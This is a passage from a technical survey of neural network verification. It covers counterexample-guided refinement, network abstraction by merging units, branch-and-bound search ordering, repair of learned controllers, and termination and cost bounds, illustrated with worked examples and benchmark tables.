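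The same factors also give a suspect for the test described earlier. The tool sets each factor to the extreme that takes the output furthest into the unsafe set, drops the error factors, and runs the network on the input that the remaining factors define. In the running example, the suspect is again $x_0 = 1$, which is spurious.

Koller and colleagues tested the refinement on two groups of problems from the 2024 neural network verification competition: the ACAS Xu networks, checked without the aircraft, and networks that classify sentences.

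| Problems | Refinement | Mean sub-problems | Proved safe | Confirmed failures | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | off | 1,611 | 138 | 47 | 32.5 s |
| ACAS Xu networks | on | 652 | 138 | 47 | 15.1 s |
| Sentence classifiers | off | 4,402 | 298 | 575 | 19.9 s |
| Sentence classifiers | on | 1,529 | 311 | 652 | 12.4 s |

Refinement cut the number of sub-problems by 60 and 65 per cent. On ACAS Xu it saved time but settled no additional problems, because the tool already solved almost all of the problems there. On the sentence classifiers it settled 90 more problems, 77 of them by finding real failures. Refinement helped more with finding failures than with proofs, probably because discarding safe inputs concentrates the search where failures can still occur.

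In a separate test on the sentence classifiers, limited to 50 rounds, suspects from the zonotope led to 647 failures, against 257 for the fast gradient sign method, a simple attack that follows the network's gradient. Stronger attacks exist, so this is a weak comparison. The complete tool matched the best competition result on four of eight benchmarks, but on the sentence classifiers it completed 311 proofs to alpha-beta-CROWN's 421.

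### Shrinking the network and restoring it

A verifier can also approximate the network by a smaller one. In *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019) applied the refinement loop from model checking to this kind of approximation. They aim to prove that a single output never exceeds a limit. They merge units so that the smaller network's output is never below the original's. A proof for the smaller network therefore also holds for the original.

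Units can be merged safely only if they affect the output in the same way. The method therefore copies units until each copy's outgoing weights all have the same sign and raising its value either always raises or always lowers the output. This makes the network up to four times as large. Two units in the same layer and of the same type can then merge. If raising them raises the output, the merged unit takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing weights.

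In the paper's example, three such units have incoming weights $(1, -2)$, $(4, -1)$ and $(2, -3)$, and merge into one with weights $(4, -1)$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the original units output 1, 4 and 2, and the merged unit outputs 4. If this input is a spurious counterexample, the method scores each original unit by multiplying the difference between each of its incoming weights and the merged unit's by the difference in output, and keeping the largest product. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the method separates the first unit again and the verifier retries the proof.

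This score does not measure how strongly the restored unit affects the network's output, so a unit with a large error and tiny outgoing weights could rank first even though restoring it would barely change the result. DRG-BaB accounts for this effect with the factor $|A_j|$.

Elboher and colleagues combined the loop with the verifier Marabou and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, again without the aircraft. With a limit of 20 hours per problem, the loop solved 58 of 90 problems about distant aircraft, against 35 for Marabou alone. On a second set of 900 problems, which asked whether small changes to the inputs could change the network's advice, the loop solved 805 and Marabou 893. The loop was faster on the problems it did solve, with a median of 0.026 seconds against 15 seconds. They also tried using sampled inputs to decide when to stop merging, to keep the first small network from being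 too crude. Merging as far as possible was almost always faster, because very small networks are so quick to check that extra rounds add little time.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, reduced the network's initial growth from four times to two and added a second way to shrink it, by removing units. When a counterexample is spurious, their tool, NARv, repeatedly applies the split or recovery that regains the most accuracy until the counterexample disappears. A recovered unit can depend on other changes, so NARv tracks these dependencies to keep the small network a valid over-approximation.

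On 900 ACAS Xu problems with input changes of up to 0.04, NARv solved 886. The older tool solved 327 when samples guided the merging and 233 when it merged as far as possible. With changes of up to 0.01, the older tool solved 892 problems in its better version and NARv solved 888, but NARv took 50 seconds on average and the older tool took 629. Much of the difference comes from the size of the final networks, which averaged 210 to 271 hidden units in NARv and 684 to 887 in the older tool. The original networks have 300. The older method's copying makes the network up to four times larger, and each refinement step undoes some of the merging that shrank it. Neither experiment compares refinement guided by the counterexample with refinement that ignores it, so they don't show how much the counterexample contributes.

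The loop calls a slow verifier in every round, even when the small network is so crude that it obviously violates the requirement. *CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) attacks the small network first. The attack starts from ten random inputs and moves each up to ten steps along the gradient towards a violation. If the attack finds a violation, the tool runs the original network on the same input, and either reports a real failure or refines the small network and attacks again. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails. It also uses the attack to decide when to stop merging.

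On the 90 problems about distant aircraft, with a three-hour limit, this tool solved 62 and the older loop solved 41. The full method called the verifier once per problem on average, compared with 2.24 times for the older loop. Each problem needs at least one call, because the requirement holds in all 90 and an attack can't prove that.

Comparing 62 with 41 overstates the benefit of the attacks. On 28 other problems, the older loop wrongly reported that a small network satisfied the requirement, and Zhao and colleagues did not count these problems as solved. Developers of the older tools confirmed that networks with both very large and very small weights trigger this error. It is fairer to compare 62 with the 55 problems solved by a version of the older loop that uses attacks only to decide when to stop merging. That version made no such errors, because a concrete violating input found by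 an attack doesn't depend on the verifier's arithmetic.

On the 900 problems about small input changes, the full method solved 877 and that version 860, and it was on average almost 30 times faster on problems that both solved. Almost all of these requirements were false, so the attack usually found a real failure without calling the verifier.

Later tools have extended the loop. Liu and colleagues report that concurrent work had shown merging to be feasible for convolutional networks. Koller and colleagues list the 2024 version of Marabou among verifiers that use counterexample-guided refinement. DRG-BaB keeps the full network and refines only the bounds, so it avoids the copying step.

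### Locating the loose step in a closed loop

All five papers check a network on its own rather than in a closed loop. In a closed loop that runs for many control steps, a spurious counterexample may come from the network's bounds at any step, the plant's bounds, or the shape that encloses the states between steps. A tool has to identify the source before it can tighten the right approximation.

This is easiest when the tool unrolls the loop into one graph, as CLIPPER does. The tool computes its bound backwards from the requirement and replaces each nonlinear function by a straight line along the way. Each replacement lowers the bound by the line's error multiplied by the function's influence on the margin. The errors therefore add up exactly. For any start $x$ with real margin $m(x)$ and linear lower bound $L(x)$,

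$$m(x) - L(x) = \sum_{t,j} |A_{t,j}|\; g_{t,j}(x)$$

where $g_{t,j}(x)$ is the distance between function $j$ at step $t$ and its line, measured on the real run from $x$. The score in DRG-BaB is one term of this sum, for a network alone.

If the running example has two steps, with flat lines at both, the bounds give $x_2 \le x_1 \le x_0$. Both $x_1$ and $x_2$ can then apparently reach 1, and the spurious counterexample is $x_0 = 1$. The real run goes from 1 to 0 and stays there. At step 1 the unit's input is 1 and the line is too low by 1. At step 2 the unit's real input is 0, where the line is exact. All the excess therefore comes from step 1, and repairing that line proves both steps safe. A tool that followed the path allowed by the bounds, from 1 to 1 to 1, would measure an equal error at each step. If it repaired only step 2, the bound on $x_2$ would fall to 0 but the bound on $x_1$ would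 still be 1.

Plant equations enter the sum in the same way. Suppose the plant had an extra term, so that $x_1 = x_0 + u + 0.8(x_0 - x_0^2)$, and the tool used the exact slope $a = 1$ for the network and the crude bound $x_0^2 \ge 0$ for the plant. The tool would then get $x_1 \le 0.8x_0$, which reaches 0.8 at $x_0 = 1$, while the real run from that start ends at 0. The network's line is exact there, so all of the excess comes from the plant, and splitting the ReLU unit would leave the bound at 0.8. Replacing the plant's line with the tangent at $x_0 = 0.5$, which is $x_0^2 \ge x_0 - 0.25$, gives $x_1 \le 0.2$ and proves the loop safe.

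The sum can still point to the wrong step, because each line depends on the input range that the tool computed for it, and excess from earlier steps widens that range. In the two-step example, $x_1$ lies in $[-1, 0]$, but the flat line at step 1 gives $[-1, 1]$. The unit at step 2 then seems able to switch on, so the tool gives it an upper line that is too high by 0.5 at an input of 0. For the start at 1, the lower bound on $x_2$ is $-0.5$ and the true value is 0. The sum assigns this whole error to step 2, yet repairing step 1 removes it, because the unit at step 2 is then always off. A reasonable rule would be to check first whether the range at the suspect step is too wide. A computed range much wider than the one seen in simulated runs suggests that the excess entered earlier.

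Some reachability tools enclose the states in a new box at each step, which breaks the link to the starting state. The worst point at a later step may then be an unreachable state inside the box. Every bounding line in the next step may be exact at that point. In that case the excess comes from the box, and tightening the network's bounds at that step would not help. The tool would have to analyze several steps together, use a shape that fits the states better, or cut the set of states at that step.

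Zonotopes can keep the link to the starting states across steps, so the method of Koller and colleagues could in principle use a failure many steps later to discard starting states. They note that Kochdumper, Schürmann and Althoff had already used such dependencies in reachability analysis in 2020, including to identify states that lead to a failure. However, every step adds error factors, and the tool must assume the worst value for each. In the running example, errors account for a third of the computed width of $x_1$. If the tool continues from that zonotope without refining it, they account for half of the width of $x_2$, although the true set is the same at both steps. Once errors make up most of the width, the condition on the starting states excludes few states.

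Merged networks are harder to use in a control loop. The small network always overestimates the original network's output, which is enough when a larger output is always worse. In the running example, a larger command raises $x_1$, so overestimating the command is safe when checking that $x_1$ stays below 0.5. If $x_1$ also had to stay above $-1.5$, the tool would need a second small network that underestimates the command. Over several steps, a larger command now may cause a smaller one later, and whether a larger or smaller command is dangerous may depend on the state. Liu and colleagues list recurrent networks, which feed part of their output back into themselves, as an open problem for their approach, and a control loop has the same kind of feedback.

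The error sum holds for any start, so a refiner could also apply it to near misses from a falsifier, but these may be poor places to look for loose bounds. In the running example, a falsifier might return the start 0.1. The flat line gives the bound $x_1 \le 0.1$ there, which is well below the unsafe set, and the excess is only 0.1. At $x_0 = 1$, which has the same margin, the excess is 1.

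## Which regions should be searched first, and what should happen when a real failure is found?

After a few splits, a tool has many unproved pieces and must choose which one to work on next. The order matters only if the system is unsafe, because the tool can then stop refining as soon as it confirms a failure in any piece. If the system is safe, the tool has to prove every piece.

Suppose 10,000 pieces are open and a search would find a failure in 100 of them. A tool that searches the pieces in random order finds its first failure after about 99 pieces on average, while one that uses an ideal order finds a failure in the first piece. If no piece contains a failure, both tools have to go through all 10,000.

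### Searching before proving

The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues gives the usual order of work for control problems:

1. Run the gradient search described in the first section, which moves a batch of candidate inputs towards a violation. If it finds a failure, the check ends.
2. Bound the whole problem once, without splitting it. If the bound proves the requirement, the check ends. Otherwise the tool keeps the ranges it computed for the network's units and uses them in the next stage.
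3. Run branch and bound. The tool discards every piece that it can prove, splits the others, and runs a fresh gradient search inside each piece. If the time limit expires first, the result is inconclusive.

The stages that need the least computation come first. According to the tutorial, passing bounds through the network once takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation, while branch and bound may repeat that step for tens of thousands of pieces.

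The fresh searches are useful because the first one can miss a failure. Suppose the unsafe states in the running example were those at or below $-0.9$, so that starts from $-1$ to $-0.9$ fail and the margin is $x_1 + 0.9$. For negative starts, the margin falls as the start moves left, so a gradient search from any negative candidate ends at $-1$ and finds the failure. Positive candidates don't move, because the margin is 0.9 for every positive start and the gradient is zero. If every candidate were positive, the first search would find nothing. After a cut at 0, all candidates in the left piece are negative, so the new search finds the failure.

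The tutorial's algorithm keeps the unproved pieces on a stack and takes a batch from the top, so it works on the most recently split pieces first. A GPU can process tens of thousands of pieces at once, so the order matters only when there are more unproved pieces than fit in a batch.

### Ranking pieces by how suspicious they are

A simpler version of branch and bound takes the pieces in the order it created them. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABONN, a method for checking ReLU networks that instead favours pieces likely to contain a failure. Each split fixes the sign of one unit's input, so the depth of a piece is the number of units whose sign is fixed.

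Like DRG-BaB, ABONN computes a lower bound $\hat p$ on the safety margin of each piece and, if the bound is negative, runs the network on the suspected failure. If the suspect is spurious, the piece gets the score

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}}$$

where $K$ is the number of units in the network, $\hat p_{\min}$ scales the bound to a value between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5 by default. Depth counts because the verifier approximates fewer units in a deep piece, so an apparent violation there is more likely to be real. The bound counts because a more negative value suggests a worse violation.

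The bound can be misleading, though, because a loose approximation also makes it more negative, as happens for the safe cell $[0, 1]$ in the running example's coarse check.

ABONN therefore doesn't always follow the score. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method that balances promising branches against neglected ones. Each round starts from the original problem and moves down through the existing splits. At each split, it chooses the half with the larger value of

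$$R_a + c\,\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_a}}$$

where $R_a$ is the best score found so far in half $a$, $N_a$ is the number of pieces already examined there, $N$ is the number examined under the whole split, and $c$ is 0.2 by default. When the search reaches a piece that it hasn't split yet, it splits the piece, bounds both halves and updates the scores above them.

Suppose one half has a score of 0.45 after 15 pieces and the other has a score of 0.30 after three. The formula gives 0.575 for the first and 0.580 for the second, so the next round goes to the second half despite its lower score.

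The experiments covered 552 problems about whether small changes to an image could change a classifier's answer, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem. The table shows how many problems each method solved, either with a proof or by finding a failure.

| Network | Problems | First come, first served | alpha-beta-CROWN | ABONN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers | 112 | 95 | 96 | 92 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 104 | 59 | 43 | 57 |
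| CIFAR-10, base | 115 | 27 | 32 | 106 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 120 | 23 | 40 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 101 | 26 | 38 | 75 |

ABONN solved two to four times as many CIFAR-10 problems as the simple order, but slightly fewer MNIST problems. The comparison with alpha-beta-CROWN is less informative because the paper lists a machine with eight processor cores and no GPU, which puts alpha-beta-CROWN at a disadvantage.

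Fukuda and colleagues report violated and proved problems separately only in plots, for two of the five networks. On the two-layer MNIST network, ABONN was faster than the simple order on violated problems and about equal on proved ones, as expected. On the deep CIFAR-10 network, it was much faster on violated problems and also faster on proved ones. They suggest that the new order led to better choices of which unit to split, and leave the question to future work. In their pseudo-code, however, this choice depends only on the piece, so on proved problems the tool would create the same pieces in any order. The gain on those problems therefore remains unexplained.

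### Adding chance to the search

ABONN makes no random choices, despite the name of its search method, so if its score leads it away from a failure, running it again gives the same result. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* and present Oliva, a tool that uses the same score in two other ways. The greedy variant always follows the higher score. The randomised variant is based on simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many unpromising moves at first and fewer later.

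At each split, the randomised variant calculates

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{low}} - R_{\text{high}}}{T}\right)$$

from the scores of the two halves. With this probability it picks one of the halves at random, and otherwise it takes the one with the higher score. The temperature $T$ starts at 1 and falls by 1 per cent in every round. For scores of 0.45 and 0.30, the search initially takes the lower-scoring half about 43 per cent of the time. After 300 rounds, it does so about 2 per cent of the time.

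Zhang and colleagues tested both variants on 690 image-classifier problems, again with 1,000 seconds for each. The greedy variant solved 539, one run of the randomised variant solved 510, and the simple order solved 276. The greedy variant solved 40 problems that the randomised variant missed, and missed 11 that the randomised variant solved.

Randomness helps when a search can be repeated. On 34 violated problems, repeated runs of the randomised variant found failures in many of the harder cases where ABONN found none. In one case, ABONN still hadn't found the failure after Zhang and colleagues let it run past the time limit. But several runs take several times as long as one, so in most of this comparison the randomised variant had more computing time than ABONN.

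Oliva's benefit was clearest on violated problems, where greedy search had a median speed-up over the simple order of about 2.5 on the base CIFAR-10 network and about 3 on the deep one. On proved problems, both variants were generally about as fast as the simple order. The largest speed-up on a single problem was about 81, but the median over all problems was 2.2.

Another of their experiments suggests that much of the speed-up has little to do with estimating where failures are. When they varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 on 25 problems, the average speed-up of greedy search stayed between 3.39 and 4.69. At $\lambda = 1$, the score depends only on depth, so greedy search continues with the deepest unproved piece and ignores the bound. This was still more than three times as fast as first come, first served, which has to bound all the shallow pieces before it reaches any deep ones. A stack like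 the one in the alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial also reaches deep pieces early, so Oliva's score would probably give a smaller speed-up over a stack than over first come, first served.

Fukuda et al. and Zhang et al. tested their methods only on networks outside a control loop. In a loop, each piece requires a reachability computation over many steps, so avoiding unnecessary pieces could save more time. A tool that cuts the starting set would have to measure depth differently, for example by counting the cuts that produced each piece.

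Simulated runs could also improve the score, because they help distinguish a loose bound from a real danger. Suppose one cell has a margin bound of $-0.5$ and a smallest simulated margin of 0.5, while another has a bound of $-0.1$ and a smallest simulated margin of 0.01. ABONN's score would rank the first cell higher if both were at the same depth, but the second is more promising to search for a failure.

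Sometimes the aim is also to prove as much of the starting set as possible rather than to find failures. The partial proof that Clavière and colleagues obtained for ACAS Xu was useful in itself. A tool without enough time to finish can prove more of the starting set by taking the easiest cells first, whereas ABONN's score would prioritize the cells that look furthest from a proof.

### Stopping or excluding the failing region

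Alpha-beta-CROWN stops at the first real failure, and engineers who plan to retrain the controller anyway lose little as a result. But a single failure doesn't show how much of the starting set is affected. In the version of the running example where states at or below $-0.9$ are unsafe, a failing run from $-1$ could mean that only a tiny region of starting states fails or that all of them do.

The tool could instead set the failing cell aside and continue with the others. A cell that contains a failing start cannot be proved safe as a whole, so the tool should split it only to recover the safe starts around the failure. In the example, suppose the tool has cut the starting set at $-0.5$ and 0 and found the failure at $-1$. Because $x_1$ equals $x_0$ for negative starts, cutting the failing cell $[-1, -0.5]$ at $-0.75$ and $-0.875$ lets the tool certify all starts except those in $[-1, -0.875]$.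 These make up 6.25 per cent of the starting set, slightly more than the 5 per cent that really fails.

Such a proof is useful only if someone can enforce the smaller starting set. An operator can refuse to launch a drone from a given position but can't choose where another aircraft will appear. Starts that can't be excluded can be handled with a shield, a monitor that replaces the controller's dangerous commands. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Corsi and colleagues that uses verification before deployment to find the regions where a shield has to be active.

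### Retraining on a finer grid

The third response is to change the controller, most obviously by adding the failing runs to the training data and training the network further. This changes weights throughout the network, so it can introduce new failures and it invalidates earlier proofs. Kresse and colleagues also note that repeated retraining on counterexamples isn't guaranteed to end.

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, make training and verification part of the same loop. They divide the state space into cells and give the network the bounds of a cell as its input, instead of the exact state. The network therefore gives the same command for every state in a cell. The loop has three steps:

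1. Train the network on the current cells.
2. Bound where each cell's states can go in one step under its command, and add a transition to every cell that this set overlaps. Then run a model checker on the resulting finite model.
3. If the requirement fails, split the cells that the model checker returns as counterexamples, and go back to training.

The tool doesn't have to bound the network, because each cell has only one command. In Jin and colleagues' example, a car has to build up enough speed to climb out of a valley. One cell contains positions from 0 to 0.2 and velocities from 0 to 0.02. Under a command of 0.001, its successors have positions between 0 and 0.22 and velocities between $-0.0035$ and 0.0165, whatever the size of the network.

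In the methods described so far, splitting a cell usually lets the tool analyze a fixed controller more precisely. In Trainify, it also lets the next controller choose a different command in each half, where the old one had to choose one for the whole cell. To limit the number of cells, Jin and colleagues split only along variables that appear in the requirement. If the car has to reach a certain position, they halve the cell's range of positions and keep its range of velocities the same.

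Jin and colleagues don't test whether a counterexample is real before refining. The counterexample is a whole cell, which may contain states that no run reaches, and its starting state is unknown. Spurious failures may therefore trigger some rounds of splitting and retraining. Jin and colleagues accept these extra rounds because finer cells also tend to improve the controller.

Trainify was tested on six standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. Every controller trained this way satisfied all of its requirements, and simulation found no violations. For conventionally trained controllers, the reachability tool Verisig 2.0 proved only 8 of 16 cases. The difference overstates how unsafe these controllers were, because Verisig didn't support some of the requirements and was inconclusive on others. But simulation did find real violations of several requirements. Training on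 cells had little effect on performance. In ten comparisons, the average reward with it was higher in four, equal in four and lower in two.

### Repairing only the commands that matter

Kresse and colleagues also use controllers with one command per cell, but their tool, ReachECO, tries to repair a trained controller that has failed verification by replacing only a few commands. Choosing which ones to replace is difficult because the command that makes a crash unavoidable may come several steps before the crash.

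Suppose a car is 7.5 metres from a wall and travels 4 metres per step. Each step of braking reduces its speed by 1 metre per step, and the controller brakes only when the wall is less than 5 metres away. The car moves to 3.5 metres without braking, brakes and moves to 0.5 metres, then hits the wall while still braking. Changing either of the last two commands wouldn't prevent the crash. If the car brakes at 7.5 metres, it moves to 4.5, 2.5 and then 1.5 metres from the wall, where it stops.

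ReachECO finds this point by computing reachable boxes forwards in time until a command could lead from one of them into danger, then working backwards. It first tries other commands for that box. If none is safe, it goes back one step and looks for a command after which the system can stay safe for two steps, then goes back another step and looks for three, and so on. Every state the system might reach after the new command needs a safe next command too, so the search has the form of a game in which the tool chooses commands and an opponent chooses any outcome the boxes allow.

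Repairs for different failures can conflict because one cell can have only one command. A solver therefore looks for a single set of commands that satisfies all the repairs and stays close to the original controller. ReachECO then resumes the forward check from the earliest step that the change affects. If ReachECO ends with a repaired controller, the proof covers that controller. Otherwise, it reports that it found no repair.

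The method also keeps a set of states from which it has shown that failure is unavoidable, and treats any command that leads to one of them as unsafe. On a cruise-control task where the car starts up to 30 metres behind another, the repair took 163 seconds on average without this set and 29 seconds when the tool built the set during the search.

For starts up to 100 metres, Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with several ways to retrain or patch a controller. Some methods used the exact set of states from which a collision is unavoidable, and others used only the requirement that the cars not collide. The times include both verification and repair, except where noted.

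| Method | Knows the unavoidable collisions | Proved safe | Mean time | Commands changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining, same type of controller | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| Local patch, ReLU network | yes | not checked | 88 s (repair only) | 1.2% |
| ReachECO | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Retraining in simulation | no | no | 47 s (repair only) | 41.4% |

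Retraining until the proof succeeded changed far more of the controller than ReachECO did. The local patch changed the least, but the verifier couldn't handle the patched network, so nobody knows whether the patch works. The patch also started from a safer network, which makes the 1.2 per cent figure hard to compare. Retraining in simulation without knowledge of the unavoidable collisions produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

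ReachECO repairs a controller when a safety proof fails, so it doesn't need a confirmed failure. In a task where a car steers around two obstacles, the original controller was safe in all 1,000 simulated runs, but the check was inconclusive because a reachable box overlapped an obstacle after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds and proved the new controller safe. Simulated runs almost never reached some of those cells. The original commands there may have been dangerous in rare cases that the simulations missed, or they may have been harmless and the computed boxes too large. The repair produces a proof in either case, but it doesn't show which explanation is right and may replace commands that were already safe.

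For the third task, spacecraft docking, Kresse and colleagues trained three controllers and repaired them as needed. The checks covered more than 850 steps, until the spacecraft reached the docking region.

| Controller | Safe simulated runs before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 h |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 h |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 h |

Even for the third controller, less than 0.001 per cent of the cells were changed. CLIPPER and CORA were both inconclusive on a 40-step docking problem from the same competition, but this doesn't show that ReachECO is the better verifier. CLIPPER and CORA checked an existing neural network, while ReachECO checked newly trained controllers with constant commands in each cell, which are much easier to analyse.

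That restriction is the main limit on ReachECO. An ordinary ReLU network can give a different command at every state, so a tool would have to bound the network inside each cell before searching for a replacement. The tasks have at most a handful of state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the most important challenge. A deep search over future commands can also become very slow. With 11 candidate commands per box, the search was infeasible on the 100-metre cruise-control task without knowledge of the unavoidable collisions. The 19-second result came from a version that tried only full braking, which works because full braking is the best response when a car is too close. Tasks without an obvious safe command would need the wider search.

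## Is refinement guaranteed to finish, and at what cost?

Splitting is certain to end in a proof if the system is safe with room to spare and the bounds tighten as the cells shrink. Suppose the excess in a cell of width $w$ is at most $cw$ for some constant $c$, and every run has a safety margin of at least $m$. The computed margin of the cell is then at least

$$m - cw$$

which is positive once $w < m/c$. A tool that keeps halving the cells it can't prove reaches this width after finitely many cuts, and by then it has proved them all.

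Xiang and colleagues prove a limit of this form, $\gamma w$, for interval bounds on a network, with $c = \gamma$. Interval propagation through one layer widens a box by at most a fixed factor, so the output box is at most $\gamma$ times as wide as the input box. The excess is part of the output box, so it can't be wider. This argument counts the whole box as excess even where the bounds are exact, so much wider cells often succeed in practice. In a control loop, the plant step adds its own factor to $c$.

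### How many cells

If the starting set is a box with $n$ sides of length $L$, covering it with cells of width $m/c$ takes about

$$\left(\frac{cL}{m}\right)^{n}$$

cells. With $cL/m = 10$, that is 10 cells for one state variable, 100 for two and a million for six. A tool that only halves cells has to go to 16 per side, which makes nearly 17 million. Halving the margin multiplies the count by $2^n$, or 64 for six variables. At the speed of Everett and colleagues' fast formula on their six-variable quadrotor, a million cells would take about 30 hours, and the $10^{12}$ cells for a twelve-variable model more than 3,000 years.

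Better bounds can reduce the exponent. If a plant equation contains $x^2$ and the tool replaces it with the tangent at the middle of the cell, the error is at most $w^2/4$, so halving the cell width cuts this bound to a quarter. When the whole excess is at most $qw^2$, cells narrower than $\sqrt{m/q}$ are enough, and the count is about $(qL^2/m)^{n/2}$. With $qL^2/m = 10$ and six variables, that is 1,000 cells. The exception is cells where a ReLU unit switches. There the error of the upper line can be as large as a quarter of the unit's input range, which shrinks only in proportion to the cell width.

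The formula is also an upper bound, because only starts with small margins need the narrowest cells. Suppose the margin is $m$ at one corner of the starting set and rises by at least $g$ per unit of distance from it. At width $w$, the unproved cells all lie within about $cw/g$ of that corner, so there are at most about $(c/g)^n$ of them, however small $w$ is. With $c/g = 2$ and six variables, each round of halving leaves at most about 64 unproved cells, and a smaller margin adds only a few rounds. The bound is still exponential in $n$, but with a smaller base. This reduction does not occur in the running example, because the margin is 0.5 for every start from 0 to 1, so that whole range needs narrow cells.

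### Longer horizons

The constant $c$ usually grows with the number of steps. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, derive how fast for a method that encloses the states in boxes. Without disturbances, and with a network that acts continuously, the distance $E(t)$ between a run and the edges of its computed box satisfies

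$$E(t) \;\le\; e^{\kappa t}\,E(0) + \frac{\ell\,(e^{\kappa t}-1)}{\kappa}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $E(0)$ is at most the width of the cell, $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in the bounds on the network, $\ell$ measures how strongly the plant responds to the command, and $\kappa$ is the rate at which the boxes expand. Smaller cells reduce both $E(0)$ and $\varepsilon$, but if $\kappa$ is positive, the factors multiplying them grow exponentially with time. If boxes widen by 10 per cent per step, $c$ grows about 17-fold over 30 steps. With six state variables, this multiplies the cell count by about 28 million.

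If $\kappa$ is negative, the first term fades and the second levels off at $\ell\varepsilon/|\kappa|$, so a longer horizon needs hardly any extra cells. But it can be hard to show that $\kappa$ is negative. Harapanahalli and colleagues give a simple upper estimate, the plant's own expansion rate plus a term for the network's sensitivity. The sensitivity term is never negative, so the estimate can't be negative if the plant alone makes the boxes expand, even when the controller stabilises the plant.

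Their algorithm delays the cuts until the boxes start to grow. When it predicts that a box will be too wide at the next command, it goes back to the box at the previous command and halves every side, which makes $2^n$ pieces. On a vehicle with four state variables, this took 3.33 seconds and gave a final volume of 0.787, compared with 4.27 seconds and 0.803 for a version that cut only the starting set. The improvement is worthwhile, but small compared with the growth in the formula. The user sets a maximum depth for the cuts, so the algorithm always stops, with or without a proof.

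### Safe with no margin

Suppose that in the running example any $x_1$ above 0 is unsafe. The loop is still safe, since $x_1 = \min(x_0, 0)$, but every start from 0 to 1 ends exactly at the limit. The smallest margin $m$ is therefore zero, and no positive cell width $w$ satisfies $w < m/c$. For a cell of width $w$ to the right of 0, the coarse check bounds $x_1$ by $[-w, w]$. This interval contains unsafe values for any positive $w$, so the check fails however small the cells are.

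The bound with slope 1 still proves the loop safe with one cell, because it gives $x_1 \le 0$ and 0 is allowed. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) point out in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* that interval propagation is the special case of CROWN in which every bounding line is flat. Flat lines approach the true function as the cell shrinks but never follow its slope, so they always leave some excess where the function rises or falls.

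A zero-margin proof therefore needs a bound that is exact at the worst starts, however much we split. Rounding can also prevent such a proof. The weights here are whole numbers, but with arbitrary weights a sound tool must round its bounds outwards, so the final bound would usually be slightly above 0 and the check would be inconclusive.

### Safe and failing starts in one cell

Now suppose the controller brakes too weakly, with $u = -0.4\max(0, x_0)$, and the unsafe set begins at 0.5 again. A positive start $x_0$ ends at $0.6x_0$, so every start from $5/6$ upwards fails. A cell with $5/6$ in its interior contains both safe and failing starts, so no bound, however tight, can prove the whole cell safe or failing. Repeated halving of $[0, 1]$ never cuts at exactly $5/6$, so one such cell always remains.

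For a piece $[a, a+w]$, the coarse check gives $x_1 \in [0.6a - 0.4w,\; 0.6a + w]$. It proves the piece safe if the upper end is below 0.5, and failing if the lower end is at least 0.5. The results for $[0, 1]$ are:

| Width of pieces | Proved safe | Undecided | Proved failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 0 to 0.625 | 0.625 to 1 (3 pieces) | none |
| 1/16 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.875 (2 pieces) | 0.875 to 1 |
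| 1/32 | 0 to 0.78125 | 0.78125 to 0.875 (3 pieces) | 0.875 to 1 |
| 1/64 | 0 to 0.8125 | 0.8125 to 0.84375 (2 pieces) | 0.84375 to 1 |

Two or three pieces stay undecided at every width, but they cover less and less of the range. Exact bounds would leave one.

With more state variables, the boundary between safe and failing starts is a surface, and the cells along it are undecided. A grid over $n$ variables with $N$ cells per side has $N^n$ cells, and a smooth boundary crosses roughly $N^{n-1}$ of them, or about $1/N$ of the total. For six variables, reducing that share to 10 per cent leaves about 100,000 undecided cells, and reducing it to 1 per cent leaves about 10 billion. A tool that maps the safe starts therefore has to stop at some smallest cell width and report any cells still undecided.

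A tool that only needs a verdict on the whole starting set can stop at the first confirmed failure, and if the smallest margin is negative, splitting will eventually find one. Suppose the worst start has a margin of $-m$ and the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance. Every start closer than $m/K$ to the worst one also fails, so once the cells are narrower than $2m/K$, a simulation from the centre of the cell containing the worst start fails. With the weak controller, the worst start is 1, its margin is $-0.1$, and $K$ is 0.6, so any width below $1/3$ is enough. For example, the simulation from 0.875, the centre of the cell $[0.75, 1]$, ends at 0.525, which is a failure.

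A method that bounds every cell and simulates from its centre thus ends with a proof or a failure unless the smallest margin is exactly zero. *Safety verification of non-linear hybrid systems is quasi-decidable* proves a similar theorem for systems with continuous motion and discrete modes. Its algorithm terminates on every robust problem, meaning one whose answer stays the same when the system changes slightly. *Termination Analysis of Safety Verification for Non-linear Robust Hybrid Systems* proves that a refinement loop that splits the state space into boxes terminates if the system is robustly safe.

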